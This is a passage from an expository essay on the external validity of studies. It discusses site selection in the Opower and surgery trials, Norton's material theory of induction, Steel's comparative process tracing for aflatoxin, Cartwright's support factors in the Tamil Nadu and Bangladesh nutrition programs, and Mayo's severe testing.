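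Selection can also reverse the direction of an association. In UK Biobank, older volunteers reported better health than younger ones. No causal effect varied in that case, and the association would have had the right sign if everyone invited had taken part.

### Which places get studied

Allcott explains when trials at many sites support a more general claim than a trial at one. Extrapolating from one site to another requires assuming that the effect is the same at both, at least among similar people. When extrapolating from many sites to many others, the effect can differ at every site, provided that the differences average out, which they will if the studied sites are as good as randomly selected. Otherwise, further trials at the same kinds of site will make the estimate more precise but leave it biased.

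Opower's first sites were not chosen at random. The founders started with personal connections, made cold calls, and approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more interested in the letters, and so were their customers. Publicly owned utilities tended to join early. Many for-profit utilities waited until others had shown that the program worked, and their customers responded less. Utility managers often started with the households that used the most electricity, which had the most to save, and extended the program to the others later.

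The experiment that gave academics the idea used a still more selected sample. Researchers hung notices on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, and the effects were three to six times as large as those in even the first ten Opower programs.

A utility with a limited budget is right to start with the customers who will save most. But the traits that make a place a sensible starting point often make its results a poor guide to how the program will do in later places. This is probably true of many programs besides Opower's.

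Allcott found signs of the same pattern elsewhere. A global database lists 1,903 microfinance institutions, which make small loans to poor people, and about 2% of them have taken part in randomized trials. The participants differed significantly from the others on six of eight characteristics, including loan size and staff per borrower. American evaluators who wanted to run trials of job training in the 1980s approached 200 sites, and 16 agreed.

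In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the procedure and low death rates. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. But patients at hospitals outside the trials turned out to die at significantly higher rates, and for some of them drugs might have been the better choice. More generally, American hospitals that have hosted trials are larger and perform more operations each year than those that have not, and surgeons tend to get better results where they operate more often. These comparisons give a reason to expect that a trial of surgery will overstate the benefit elsewhere, but they don't measure how much any particular treatment effect differs, since hospitals also differ in whom they treat.

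The projects in psychology have a milder version of the problem. *Many Labs 2* covered 36 countries and territories, but its samples came from teams that were able and willing to run the study, not from a random selection of the world's population. Agreement among the samples is therefore evidence about the kinds of people such teams can reach. That is still far more than a single laboratory can offer, and anyone who thinks a result would fail elsewhere can check the 125 samples for signs of that.

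By February 2013, Opower's trials included about one in 12 American households. Participating utilities still had richer and more environmentally minded customers than other utilities, but by then a disproportionate number were profit-making companies, whose customers saved less. Allcott adjusted for such differences and concluded that national savings would probably be lower than the trial average. He also found signs that the sites differed in ways he had not measured, and doubted that even 111 randomized trials of the same letter were enough for an unbiased prediction.

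## What can justify the assumptions

Allcott had 111 trials of the same letter and still doubted that they could predict the savings at the next utility. That utility must assume something about its own customers to decide whether to send the letters, and it needs a reason to prefer one assumption to another. Philosophers and scientists have looked for such reasons in a general rule of inference, facts about the particular subject, knowledge of how causes work, and tests that a false claim would probably fail.

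### A rule for every subject

The most ambitious proposal is a rule that works everywhere, such as "if every A examined so far is a B, then all A's are B's", or the principle that nature is uniform. Mark Petticrew and Iain Chalmers defended a cautious version for medicine in *The Lancet* in 2011, arguing that doctors should assume a result applies to their own patients unless there is good reason to believe otherwise.

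The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *Where's the Rigor When You Need It?*, objects that this is the old inference from some white swans to all swans, but usually based on one or two studies instead of thousands of birds. She recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food whenever the farmer comes in the morning and is right until Christmas, when he kills it. A randomized trial would not have helped the chicken, because it would have given the same result.

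Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences to show what is wrong with rules that consider only an inference's form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. These inferences have the same form, so such a rule must accept both or reject both. But chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the one about bismuth, while the one about wax is unsafe because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

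Requiring the A's to be "uniform" doesn't help unless someone can say in what respect they must be uniform, and for bismuth and wax that depends on chemistry. More specific principles are no longer general. For example, one of the postulates Russell published in 1948 ruled out action at a distance, so on his account nobody could reason from experience in a universe where distant objects act on each other.

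Even a rule that distinguished bismuth from wax would need a defense. As Hume saw, defending it by its past successes would rely on the rule itself. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a crystal gazer who, when challenged, looks into the ball and announces that crystal gazing will succeed in future. Salmon also described a rule for predicting the opposite of what has usually happened. This rule has usually failed, so by its own reasoning it will succeed next time. Since bad rules can support themselves in this way, a rule's ability to do so is no reason to trust it.

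A defender could instead appeal to a second rule, and argue that the first rule's reliability is the best explanation of its past successes. But then inference to the best explanation needs a defense, and so does whatever rule provides it. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton follows this regress and runs out of plausible rules after a few steps. Some people stop at the probability calculus, but Norton argues that all the standard defenses of it as a universal logic of evidence are circular.

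Petticrew and Chalmers reply on practical grounds that a doctor must treat the patient somehow and the alternatives may be worse. In some fields, researchers can also measure how often a default like theirs succeeds. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, compared experiments on rats, mice and hamsters and found that a chemical that causes cancer in one species also does so in a second about 75% of the time. The 75% figure is useful only if it is well above the share of all tested chemicals that cause cancer in the second species. It also comes from closely related animals in similar experiments, so it supports a rule only for rodents.

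### Facts about the subject

Norton concludes that there are no universal rules of induction. The inference about bismuth is good because samples of the same chemical element generally have the same physical properties. No such fact exists for wax. Norton says "generally" because some elements, such as sulfur, have several forms with different melting points. Norton calls this view a *material theory* of induction, and argues that it avoids Hume's problem because that problem is about justifying a universal rule.

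Norton argues that scientists inferred the uniformity of elements from other facts, which they had also inferred. Norton denies that this regress is harmful, and illustrates it with the claim that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, which follows from the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz defended that law by going through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries. Each part of the argument drew on earlier work, such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces. Tracing the evidence further back leads to more ordinary physics and requires no increasingly doubtful rules.

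John Worrall and Tom Kelly objected that the process could never have started. Before anyone had made a first generalization, people would have known only particular facts, none general enough to support one. Norton replies that scientists can adopt a general hypothesis provisionally, use it, and look for evidence for it later. If they find none, they have to give up whatever they inferred with it.

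This creates loops, in which two claims support each other. For example, the conservation of mass and the conservation of energy have supported each other since Einstein showed that mass and energy are equivalent. Norton thinks a loop is harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined. The crystal gazer's loop is harmful because the same kind of argument supports rival methods equally well.

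A skeptic can accept all of physics as a description of events up to today and still imagine that everything will be different tomorrow. Norton's network cannot exclude this possibility, because nobody has made tomorrow's observations. Norton does not try to exclude it, since inductive inferences can, by definition, fail.

For studies of people, the bigger difficulty is that researchers seldom have a dense network of well-supported facts to rely on. Norton accepts that justification in a young science may be only partial, with researchers using some hypotheses before anyone has found support for them. Much research on people is at that stage. His theory is still useful there because it helps researchers see what kind of assumption to look for. For example, a health department can check whether people in the next region are similar in age and weight to its own residents, but it cannot check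 whether nature is uniform.

Norton also holds that a fact can justify an inference even if the scientist is unaware of it. De Grefte, in *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*, takes this to commit Norton to a theory of knowledge in which people can have justified beliefs without being able to say what justifies them. Norton rejects the connection and says the material theory is only about logical support. Either way, a department deciding what to do needs to know the relevant facts.

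### How the cause works

The most helpful facts are often about mechanisms, the steps by which a cause produces its effect. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) gives the example of benoxaprofen, a drug that did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers. Doctors who considered this would have had a reason not to extend the trial results to frail old patients.

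Using mechanisms to support a generalization leads to a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. Suppose researchers know how a chemical causes cancer in rats and want to know whether it also causes cancer in humans. They need to check that the same steps occur in humans. But if they established every step in humans, they would already have their answer and would not need the rat study.

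Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*, which *Models and mechanisms* also proposes. Researchers identify the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. Late stages are especially informative because an earlier difference matters only if it changes a later stage.

Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by mold. It causes liver cancer much more readily in rats than in mice, so a researcher who wanted to generalize to humans had to choose between them. People exposed to it did have more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of the same disease. Laboratory work compared the three species step by step:

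- The body first converts the poison into another compound. Mice, rats and humans all do this in a similar way, and mice do it fastest.
- Mice then detoxify the compound very effectively. Rats and humans do not.
- In rat liver cells, the compound attaches to DNA and causes a particular kind of mutation. Researchers found the same kind of mutation in human cells in the laboratory.

Steel concluded that the rat is the better guide to humans.

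Howick and colleagues reply that this doesn't escape the circle, because each comparison required a study of humans, which made the rodent study redundant. That seems too strong. They point out that the human evidence on detoxification came from blood samples in a laboratory and did not include any cancers. The rat study linked the poison to tumors, and the human samples showed that people process the poison more like rats than mice, so neither was enough alone.

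The argument still assumes that the remaining steps, from mutation to tumor, are similar in both species. It shows only that the poison can cause cancer in humans, not how many cancers an ordinary diet would cause. Gold and colleagues treat estimating that number as a separate extrapolation, from the nearly toxic doses that rodents receive to the low doses people get.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, adds that the aflatoxin case was unusually favorable because people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer. Governments more often want to know about something they haven't tried. Suppose that free bed nets reduced malaria in one country, and another country is considering them. The nets will work there only if people hang them over their beds, and people in some places have used them for fishing. If nobody in the second country has a net, nobody can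 tell from its records how people there would use one. Handing out nets to find out would answer the question directly and make the first country's trial unnecessary.

Khosrowi suggests using evidence that economists tend to neglect. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents, or people who know them well, what they would do with a net. The answers may be unreliable, since people who want free nets have a reason to promise to hang them. But they could reveal a serious problem in advance, and they wouldn't make the trial redundant, because interviews can't establish how much malaria the nets prevent. Khosrowi (2021) used the circle to set two requirements for any method of extrapolation: it must not demand too much additional evidence, and the original study must remain relevant to the conclusion.

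A plausible mechanism can also mislead. Doctors knew that extra heartbeats after a heart attack were a sign of danger, so they expected drugs that suppressed them to save lives. A trial randomly assigned 1,727 patients to one of three such drugs or a placebo. Two of the drugs had a harmful effect that nobody had suspected, and 4.5% of the patients taking them died of heart rhythm problems or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on the placebo.

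Knowing a mechanism is therefore more useful for doubting a generalization than for establishing one. Doctors needed to know of only one step that would go wrong to doubt that benoxaprofen was safe for old people, but to predict that the heart drugs would save lives, they needed to know that every step would work and that the drugs had no other important effects.

### Why working there is not enough

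Cartwright applies similar reasoning to social programs. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, separates three claims that people often run together: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A randomized trial can establish that it works somewhere. Cartwright writes the causal principle for each person in the study as

outcome = *a* + *b* × treatment + *W*

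where *W* stands for other causes and *b* for everything the treatment needs in order to act on that person. The trial estimates the average of *b* among its participants. Unless the numbers happen to coincide, the average will be the same elsewhere only if the same principle holds there and the *support factors* behind *b* occur in the same combinations. The trial provides no evidence about either condition.

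Cartwright's main example is a program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave extra food to young children and taught their mothers about nutrition. Independent surveys found that severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. The World Bank's evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the decline in malnutrition to this and other nutrition programs. Bangladesh then copied the program. A charity's assessment found that after six years, malnutrition was as common in the areas with the program as in those without it, although caregivers in the program areas had learned more about nutrition.

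Two explanations became standard. First, families in Bangladesh often gave the child the program's food and passed the child's usual share to someone else. Second, the program taught mothers, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law ran the kitchen. Cartwright thinks the same principle probably held in both places, that children do better if they get additional food and if someone who understands nutrition and cares about them controls what they eat. Handing out food and teaching mothers achieved this in Tamil Nadu but often did not in Bangladesh.

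Small differences in support factors can produce a large difference in a program's effect. Suppose a child benefits only if the food is additional, the mother controls the meals, and she has learned what to cook. If each condition holds independently in 90% of families, all three hold in 73%. If each holds in half of families, all three hold in 12.5%, and the program will do about a sixth as much good.

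To get from "there" to "here", Cartwright therefore wants evidence of four things:

- The two places share a causal principle.
- The support factors are present in the new place.
- What the program actually does there, such as handing out food, amounts to what the principle requires, such as additional feeding.
- Every step between the program and the outcome works there.

Cartwright illustrates a step that fails with an imagined policy that presses fathers to attend parenting classes. Some fathers would learn to be better parents, but in a culture where attending is humiliating, others might become angry and take it out on the child.

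The Bangladesh story has weaknesses as evidence. People put it together after the program had failed, when it is easy to find a difference that seems to explain the failure. Howick and colleagues add that acting on this explanation could have done harm, since a program that bypassed husbands and mothers-in-law might have led them to mistreat the mothers. The evidence that the Indian program succeeded is also weaker than a trial would have provided. The program went to the districts with the worst nutrition, which may have had more room to improve than the comparison districts. But Cartwright notes that the information about mothers-in-law came from anthropological studies, so planners could have looked for it before they started.

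Sometimes the missing evidence is easy to get. A trial in 75 Kenyan primary schools found that treating children for intestinal worms improved attendance, and it helped persuade 26 countries to adopt the treatment. The schools were near Lake Victoria, in an area with some of the country's highest infection rates. A government elsewhere could test some children for worms before buying the pills.

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, conclude that demanding external validity from a trial "expects too much" of it while undervaluing what it can contribute. They want trials to be part of a longer program of research that uses theory and other methods to discover why things work. In an earlier version (2016), they argue that a trial's estimates apply only to its own participants unless researchers can justify extending them. Those participants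 are usually a selected group and sometimes a convenience sample.

In *The trials of randomized control*, one of the journal's commentaries on the 2018 paper, Basu (2018) considers the need for trials in economics beyond dispute, because people who design policies have to judge almost every day what an intervention will do. Deaton and Cartwright could agree, since their complaint is about what people infer from trials. Allcott's results are a more direct argument against giving up trials, since trials at other utilities predicted a utility's savings better than a before-and-after comparison at the utility itself.

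In *Where's the Rigor When You Need It?*, Cartwright says that nobody can establish a general claim by following a recipe, and that it takes a "tangle" of theory, observation, experiment and criticism. This is probably right, but two experts can judge the same tangle differently, and no calculation will show how often such judgments are wrong.

### Tests that a false claim would fail

Mayo offers a standard for those judgments. Data that agree with a hypothesis may also agree with many others, so the hypothesis has to pass the kind of *severe* test that Lakens wanted, which it would very probably have failed if it were false. In *When Can Risk-Factor Epidemiology Provide Reliable Tests?*, Mayo and Spanos apply this standard to causal claims in epidemiology. A causal claim gains support when it accounts for many deliberately varied effects and would not have accounted for them so well if it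 were wrong.

A passed test supports a claim only if it tested that claim severely. Greenland's lidocaine trial severely tested the claim that the drug helped its 1,000 patients, because such a favorable result would have been very improbable if the drug had done nothing for them. But if lidocaine helped the trial's patients, the result would have been the same whether or not the drug will help next year's patients, so the trial did not test the claim about next year's patients.

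Trials in many places can test a broader claim. Suppose a program works in only 80% of places, and researchers try it in 14 places chosen at random. The probability that it works in all 14 is 0.8<sup>14</sup>, or about 4%, so 14 successes would be good evidence that it works in more than 80% of places. Similar evidence that it works in more than 90% would require 29 successes in 29 places. These figures don't apply if the places are not chosen at random. Opower's letters reduced electricity use at all 111 sites, but the sites were unusual in ways that affected the savings.

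Researchers who cannot choose places at random can choose ones where their theory seems least likely to hold. Bennett (2022), in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, recommends applying a theory more widely if it succeeds in a case where other factors point strongly to a different outcome, and more narrowly if it fails where it should have succeeded easily. For example, if even anarchist groups turn out to have hierarchies, hierarchy is probably common in social groups. Deming's preference for testing wheat in a few very different climates follows a similar logic.

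Norton argues against treating severe testing as a universal rule, because whether a test is severe depends on facts about the subject, such as which cases are difficult. If a lamp doesn't work, replacing the bulb is a good test of whether the old one has burned out, but only because a new bulb seldom fixes any other fault. The agreement among the studies of vitamin C and heart disease could have passed for a severe test until a randomized trial suggested that the studies shared a flaw. Repeating a result, as advocates of significant sameness recommend, tests a claim severely only if the repetitions could have exposed the ways it might be false.

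### What data can and cannot reach

Some assumptions behind a generalization are predictions. If a researcher assumes that a drug will work as well in New York as in Los Angeles, a trial in New York can show that it doesn't. A lender will eventually find out whether next year's borrowers resemble last year's. The evidence usually arrives after the decision and covers only that city or that year, but a researcher whose assumptions keep turning out to be wrong can learn to make different ones.

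Other assumptions can't be tested by collecting more of the same data, but can be tested with other evidence. Inviting more people to a survey will not reveal the blood pressure of those who always refuse, though their medical records might. Taking more readings on the same day will not reveal that an instrument is slightly off that day, but readings on other days will. In the bed net example, no amount of data on people without nets shows what they would do with one. Such an assumption deserves more trust once someone has looked for the other evidence.

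No trial can test a few of the assumptions. In the lidocaine trial, 6% of patients died with the drug and 14% without it. If those are the true risks for all 1,000 patients, the drug may have saved 8% of them and killed nobody, or saved 14% and killed 6%. Both possibilities fit the records, and a larger trial could not show which is true, since no patient can both receive the drug and not receive it. Knowledge of how lidocaine acts on the heart might make one of them more plausible, but nobody will be able to tell how many patients, if any, the drug killed.

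There may be nothing to discover about which infinite population a set of patients came from. Norton suggests that if no evidence of any kind could settle a question, scientists should usually treat the answer as a convention, like a unit of measurement. On that view, researchers choose the hypothetical population and should state their choice. But researchers can't choose whether a patient died because of lidocaine, even if the records can't settle the question.

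The assumption that nature will continue as before is testable every day, but only for the days that have passed.

### What each view can use

Someone who thinks that statistics describe only the people studied doesn't need a general rule, because the statistical claim covers only those people. Randomization is the kind of local fact Norton has in mind, and it makes the lidocaine trial a severe test for its own patients. On this view, researchers can also use mechanisms and varied tests, as scientific reasoning that continues after the P value is calculated, but they don't need a known mechanism. In a 2004 paper, Greenland and two colleagues defended studying associations that nobody can yet explain, and Mayo and Spanos agreed that such work can be valuable if researchers check it carefully for errors.

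Researchers who treat data as draws from a distribution assume that one process produces the observed and unobserved cases, which is close to a uniformity principle. The local facts Norton asks for can justify this assumption in particular cases, as knowledge of chromosomes does for Mendel's peas. Knowledge of mechanisms can also help researchers decide which differences between cases to ignore. Mayo's account of testing fits this view best, and Spanos, who worked on it with her, wants researchers to test the model's own assumptions first. However, some assumptions can't be tested on the same data, such as the assumption that the readings aren't all shifted by the same amount.

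Höltgen and Williamson can accept most of Norton's theory, because a local fact about borrowers is the sort of testable assumption they want in place of a hidden distribution. They would have to reject a general rule that the past is a typical sample of all cases, since their own income data are evidence against it. Knowing a mechanism, such as how a recession causes defaults, gives a lender a reason to expect next year to be different. Checking predictions on later cases can be a severe test, but only of how well a model works for the people and years it covers.

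Rothman relies mainly on mechanisms and on tests of competing explanations. Cartwright agrees that general claims don't come from extrapolating from a sample, but is much less confident that a principle found in one group of people will hold in others. Readers of Rothman who assume it will hold unless they know of a reason to doubt it are using Petticrew and Chalmers's default. They could defend that default for smoking and lung cancer by citing what is now known about how smoke affects cells, but they would need a separate defense for a nutrition program.

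A researcher needs a specific reason for every square left out of a selection diagram, so the transport calculations cannot rely on a general rule. Local facts and knowledge of mechanisms can provide such reasons, and a trial in the target population can show that they were wrong. The records of American smokers' deaths showed that people in the screening trial were not as healthy as similar people outside it, as had been assumed. Pearl and Bareinboim's theorems start from a finished diagram and don't show how to justify it. Cartwright complains that researchers put great effort into improving trials but very little into finding out what two populations have in common, and that they have hardly any agreed methods for finding this out.
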